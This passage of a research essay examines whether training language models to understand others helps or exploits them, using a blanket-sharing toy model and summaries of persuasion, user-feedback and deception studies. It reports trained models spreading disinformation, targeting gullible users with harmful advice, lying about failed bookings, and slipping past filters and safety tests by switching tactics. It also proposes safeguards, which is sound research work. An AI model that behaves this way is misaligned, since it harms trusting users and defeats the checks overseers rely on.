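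This is still the best evidence that practice with a simulated partner can help with real people, and it counts for more than another judge's score. But it covers a narrow case. The model worked with new people on a task it had already practised, writing documents. The participants wanted the assistant to succeed and had no reason to hide anything from it, unlike a friend who invents an excuse to keep the blanket. Only the participants themselves judged their documents.

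The study also did not measure whether the assistant understood anyone. A model that asks sensible questions may need to do little perspective-taking, because users can simply tell it what they want. That may be the right approach for an assistant. To test whether a model can also work out what a person hasn't said, researchers could give human participants a private reason for refusing to share the blanket, let the trained model talk to them, and then ask it what the reason was.

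## Whether better understanding of others serves them or exploits them

If a model works out that a friend won't share a blanket because they're embarrassed about lying close, it can suggest taking turns, or it can play on the embarrassment to get the whole blanket. Which of these it learns depends on the reward. A model can therefore understand another person accurately whether or not its objective gives weight to that person's interests.

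### Accuracy and weight

Suppose that training rewards a camper with

reward = w × own score + (1 − w) × partner's score

When w = 1, only the camper's own score counts, and when w = 0.5, the camper's and the friend's scores count equally. If they share the blanket, each gets 7. The camper can also manipulate the friend, for instance by faking an illness. If the trick succeeds, the camper gets 10 and the friend gets 1. If it fails, they quarrel and each gets 4.

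Better inference makes the trick more likely to succeed, because the camper knows which story the friend will believe. Say the chance rises from 0.3 to 0.8:

| | Sharing | Manipulating, 0.3 chance | Manipulating, 0.8 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward if only the own score counts | 7 | 5.8 | 8.8 |
| Reward with equal weights | 7 | 4.45 | 5.2 |
| Friend's average score | 7 | 3.1 | 1.6 |

The first figure for manipulation is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8. A selfish camper switches from sharing to manipulating once the chance of success passes one half. A camper with equal weights never switches, because manipulation would score only 5.5 even if it always worked. With these scores, sharing is the better choice at every level of accuracy if w is below two thirds.

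So with the same gain in understanding, the friend loses the blanket under one reward and is not harmed under the other. In the optimists' favour, understanding the friend better may also lead to better ways of sharing, which the example leaves out.

### The rewards researchers have used

The main experiments with simulated conversation differ a good deal in whose score they count:

| Training | What counts for each speaker | Behaviour it encouraged |
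|---|---|---|
| ToMAgent | The mean of both speakers' goal scores | Compromise, accommodation, offers of solutions |
| OMAR in SOTOPIA | The speaker's own score on all seven criteria | Compromise, empathy, promises about the future |
| OMAR in Werewolf | A win for the speaker's side | More wins for the werewolves, who win by hiding who they are |

ToMAgent corresponds to w = 0.5. Unlike the formula, it normally keeps a remark only if the mean score is at least 9, which protects both campers because neither can then score below 8. But when no remark reaches 9, ToMAgent keeps the best one, which could score 10 for one camper and 4 for the other.

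Hwang and colleagues sorted conversations by why they succeeded or failed. Untrained models relied on building rapport and repeating their requests, while trained ones compromised more and proposed more solutions. But the trained 3-billion-parameter model sometimes failed because it ignored its partner's preferences or put itself first, so equal weights in the reward evidently don't guarantee that a small model will give both sides equal consideration. The 7-billion-parameter version did this much less and more often failed by doing too little. The researchers attributed this to greater sensitivity to the partner's feelings.

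The reward that Jiang and colleagues gave OMAR in SOTOPIA is formally selfish, and it counts the friend's interests mainly through the relationship criterion. In the blanket example, manipulation gains 3 points on goal completion. If the criteria count equally and the judge takes off 4 points for the damaged friendship, sharing earns the higher reward. This protection works only if the judge notices the harm, and a lie that the friend never discovers may not lower the relationship score.

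In Werewolf, the model's reward doesn't include the other side's interests, and averaging the two sides' scores would not help. One side gets 1 and the other 0, so every game would earn 0.5 whatever anyone said, and the model would have nothing to learn from. Training a model to care about its opponents therefore requires a different game.

### Training models to win an audience

Markets often reward a speaker for winning people over, whether or not they benefit. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models for three such settings: sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements and social media posts about the news. Each message had a factual source, namely a product description, a candidate's biography or a news article, and the prompts told the models to stay truthful. For each setting, the researchers used 1,024 sources in training and another 1,024 in testing. The training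 ran as follows:

1. Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B reads a source and writes two competing messages, each after some written reasoning.
2. GPT-4o-mini plays 20 people with different biographies. Each comments on both messages and chooses one.
3. The program fine-tunes the model on the message that most of them chose, along with the reasoning behind it.
4. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learns to predict the 20 comments.

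Text feedback is training in perspective-taking, because the comments state what each simulated reader thought. If m\* is the winning message and tᵢ is the comment by reader i, the model minimises

−log p(m\* | source) − Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | source, both messages)

The trained models became somewhat more persuasive. With text feedback, Qwen beat its untrained version in 57.5% of social media contests, 53.0% of election contests and 50.5% of sales contests. Llama's figures were 52.4%, 54.9% and 55.9%.

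GPT-4o then compared the messages with their sources and flagged harmful ones. The table gives the percentage flagged before training, after training on winning messages alone, and after text feedback:

| Flagged behaviour | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9, 1.4, 1.3 | 2.3, 2.4, 2.6 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7, 30.0, 29.9 | 23.0, 24.5, 25.0 |
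| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7, 7.0, 7.2 | 5.1, 6.4, 6.4 |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.6, 1.7, 1.9 | 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7, 4.0, 4.8 | 7.8, 6.6, 5.5 |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. In another, it changed a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80.

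El and Zou mostly report relative increases, which sound more alarming. Their 188.6% rise in disinformation is Qwen's change from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, or about three more in every hundred. That increase is clear, as three runs of the check gave nearly identical results. Their 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is much weaker. It amounts to about three more pitches per thousand, and in two of the three runs the trained and untrained Llama had exactly the same rate. The abstract also combines figures that don't belong together. It sets a 4.9% gain in votes beside 22.3% more disinformation, but the votes are Llama's and the disinformation is Qwen's. (Llama's own disinformation rose by 26.2%, so the correct pair would have made the point just as well.)

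The persuasion carried over to people. El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), very close to the simulated result. This preference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), but participants didn't spend any money.

Dishonesty probably didn't produce this gain. Flagged misrepresentation rose by 0.3 percentage points while the trained model's share of choices was 6 points above 50%, so most of the extra persuasion must have come from pitches that GPT-4o considered honest. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading without selling any better, and Llama's posts became more popular and more accurate. In these results, dishonesty looks more like a by-product that the reward did nothing to prevent than a trade-off for success, which is what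 "bargain" suggests.

Learning to predict the readers' comments also made little difference to the harm compared with training on winning messages alone, though it raised the win rate slightly, by 0.2 to 1.6 points on average. This fits the separation of accuracy from weight, since both versions rewarded winning and produced more harmful messages in most cases.

When El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, the gains in persuasion remained but the harms became less consistent. Misrepresentation rose by 18.0% on average and populism by 19.3%. Campaign disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 5.7%. The direction of the main finding seems sound for populism and sales, but its size depends a lot on the audience. The models also wrote only single messages, so they never had to keep a story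 consistent under questioning.

### Learning which users to manipulate

Counting only the other person's score doesn't guarantee good treatment either, if the score measures approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to earn good ratings from simulated users. A language model played each user and rated the replies. After each round, the program used the highest-rated conversations as examples to imitate and the lowest-rated ones as examples to avoid. The conversations were only one or two exchanges long, and they covered four situations:

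- **Therapy talk.** Users describe a temptation, such as drinking or gambling, and like replies that encourage it.
- **Booking assistance.** A booking tool fails, but the user can't see the error and dislikes hearing about it.
- **Action advice.** Users wonder whether to try something harmful, and give better ratings later if they try it and enjoy it.
- **Political questions.** Users like strong agreement with their opinions.

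The original model behaved well almost everywhere. Within a few rounds, the trained models encouraged drug use and violence, reported failed bookings as successful, left out the risks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views. Some booking assistants also tried to talk users out of the trip, so that the failed booking no longer mattered. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned harmful behaviour too.

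Most people wouldn't reward a therapist for recommending alcohol, so Williams and colleagues made only some users "gameable", meaning that they give good ratings to harmful replies. The user profiles hinted at which users were gameable, for example by mentioning a tendency to follow advice without questioning it. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to identify them and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else sound advice. The result also held when the profiles didn't describe these users as gullible.

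In the blanket scene, selective manipulation requires an accurate picture of other people. Suppose a trick works nine times in ten on 2% of friends and one time in ten on the rest. A selfish camper who can't tell them apart would average 4.7 by manipulating everyone, so it shares and gets 7. A camper who recognises the gullible friends gets 9.4 from manipulating them and still shares with the rest. Its average reward rises only from 7 to about 7.05, so the training score would barely change even though the few friends who trusted it most would lose out.

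Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. They first mixed ordinary safety training into the data. Even when it made up 75% of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the models' scores on standard safety tests. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training, using four versions of the filter, none of which was clearly best. Filtering often helped, but in therapy conversations the filter passed some borderline cases, and the model learned from them to encourage harm. In booking assistance the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking instead.

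Tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change in the harmful models, and when 2% of users were gameable, the scores were the same as before training. The models' reasoning wasn't a reliable sign of harmful behavior either. When the researchers asked one model to think in writing before it answered, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user, even though the training hadn't included any written reasoning.

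All these results depend on feedback that the researchers designed to be exploitable, and they call the action-advice set-up unrealistic. They did not use real users, partly for ethical reasons. They argue that the targeting result needs only a small minority of people who reward bad advice, which seems reasonable. They also cite a user study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead people about factual and coding questions. Training on conversations of up to ten steps was too unstable to show whether longer conversations make manipulation worse.

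A later proposal, *RLHS* (2025), delays the rating until the user has acted on the assistant's advice and a model has simulated what happens next. A person or another model then rates the assistant. A traveller would rate the booking assistant after learning there was no ticket. This removes the reward for lies that come to light quickly. It should do less for harm that takes years to appear, such as that from smoking, unless the simulation runs that far ahead and gets the consequences right.

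### Rewards for inference and rewards for deception

If manipulation needs an accurate picture of the victim, then training in either skill should improve the other. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Along*, tested this with a model that guards a private fact, such as which team somebody works in. Its opponent already knows part of the answer and asks for the rest. The guard succeeds if the opponent leaves convinced of a false answer, which is hard when the guard doesn't know what the opponent can check. The researchers gave Qwen3-14B a reward for fooling the opponent, a reward for correctly inferring what the opponent knew at the start, or both:

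| Reward | Fooled an opponent with prior knowledge | Inferred the opponent's prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompted only | 13.2% | 36.0% |
| Fooling | 34.4% | 49.0% |
| Inference | 40.6% | 53.3% |
| Both | 42.4% | 58.7% |

Rewarding inference and rewarding deception each improved both skills. The reward for inference even produced slightly more deception than the reward for deception did. A second model, from the Ministral family, showed the same pattern.

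However, the prompt told every trained guard to mislead its opponent, including those rewarded only for inference, so their improvement doesn't show that understanding others makes a model deceptive. When the researchers removed the strategic hints from the prompt but kept the guard's role, the inference reward helped less, raising successful deception across all scenarios from 28.0% to 34.7%.

They also gave an untrained guard the correct list of what its opponent knew, which raised its success rate against opponents with prior knowledge from 16.7% to 59.4%. This is direct evidence that accurate information about someone's beliefs makes deceiving them easier, as the blanket example assumes.

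The deception is not necessarily bad, because the guard misleads a snooper to protect a third person's privacy, which benefits that person at the snooper's expense. Xiao and colleagues take no position on whether models should do this, and they acknowledge that others could train models for the opposite purpose.

### The optimists' reply

Optimists can point out that an assistant cannot help someone it misunderstands. A kind camper who mistakes the friend's embarrassment for anger will keep apologising without solving the problem. When w is 0.5 or lower, understanding the partner better should usually benefit the partner.

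ToMAgent offers some evidence for this. Hwang and colleagues used the same selection rule for every trained version, so the versions differ in whether they write out mental states but not in the reward. On SOTOPIA's hard scenarios, Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.36 for relationship when trained on remarks alone and 2.33 when trained on mental states as well. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from −0.35 to 1.27. A language model judged all the conversations, but the differences are large for a scale from −5 to 5.

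Understanding others can also make honesty more rewarding, even for a selfish agent. Suppose the camper learns that the friend is a late sleeper who only needs the blanket towards morning. Splitting the night might then give each of them 9 instead of 7. Manipulation still gives the camper 8.8, so even a camper with w = 1 now prefers to share. This probably helps explain why compromise increased in OMAR even though each role had its own goal.

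The reply is strongest when a deal can benefit both sides and the other person can refuse a bad one. It is much weaker when the speaker can win without the other person's informed agreement, as in the booking scenes. Cooperation like that in OMAR also depends on cooperation being rewarded. If sharing can yield only 7, or if the friend becomes easier to fool, the selfish camper goes back to manipulating. The model that harmed gullible users gave sound advice to users who rated only sound advice highly, so good behaviour towards one partner is weak evidence of good behaviour towards another.

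### Mixed rewards, varied partners and tests for deception

Including the partner in the reward is the most direct remedy, and ToMAgent shows that it is practical. But averaging the two scores can still reward exploitation. A trick that gives the camper 10 and the friend 5 averages 7.5, which is more than the 7 each would get by sharing. Rewarding the lower of the two scores would fix this, because the trick would then earn 5 and sharing would earn 7. However, that rule gives a lot of power to a partner who is never satisfied, and a model trained on it might learn to give in to anyone who complains.

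A harder problem is choosing the partner's score. The simulated users in therapy conversations gave high ratings to advice that harmed them, so any reward that included those ratings would have rewarded the harm. A simulation allows a better measure, because its designer knows what the partner wanted and can check whether they got it. With real users, someone has to find out later how things went.

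The people who choose w may also have reasons to set it high. A company that sells electronics earns money when its model persuades buyers, so it has less reason to pay for training that leads the model to sometimes talk them out of a purchase. When El and Zou tried to fine-tune a commercial model through OpenAI's service, the service rejected their election data, but they found no comparable restriction on sales or social media. Hwang and colleagues warn that their own method could help with scams and political manipulation. They recommend regulation and public education, and want applications to identify themselves clearly as AI. These measures would help people be on their guard but don't change the goal the model has learned.

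Varied partners make it harder to rely on a single trick, because a story that fools one partner will fail with another. But 98% of the users in the targeting experiment rewarded good advice, and the model learned to recognise the other 2%. Variety therefore helps only if training also protects the partners who are easiest to fool. For example, the gullible camper could find out in the morning that the illness was fake, tell the other campers and refuse to share anything the next night. SOTOPIA conversations usually end before a lie can have such consequences.

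Tests for deception have to resemble the situations in which deception was rewarded. When Williams and colleagues presented a model with two users who differed only in their character traits, it gave one sound advice and the other harmful advice. General-purpose tests missed this, so comparing such pairs should be a standard check on any model trained with user feedback. Checking messages against their sources, as El and Zou did, is also useful where a factual source exists, though it would miss a true statement that exploits someone's fears.

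Some of these tests should stay out of training altogether, because a model can learn to get around the tests it is trained on. The filtered booking assistant stopped the kind of deception that the filter could detect but switched to another kind. Methods that act on a model more directly, such as self-other overlap, may avoid part of this problem, but they have also worked unevenly in new scenarios.

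Researchers could separate accuracy from weight by training copies of one model in SOTOPIA with w set to 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, then measuring how well each copy infers its partner's hidden goal and how well the partner does. The experiment would be fairly easy to run because the judge already scores both speakers and the scenarios record both goals. If the copies understood their partners equally well but treated them differently, that would be good evidence that the reward determines how a model uses its understanding. If a low w also made the inferences less accurate, developers would face a trade-off between skill and safety, which none of these studies has measured.
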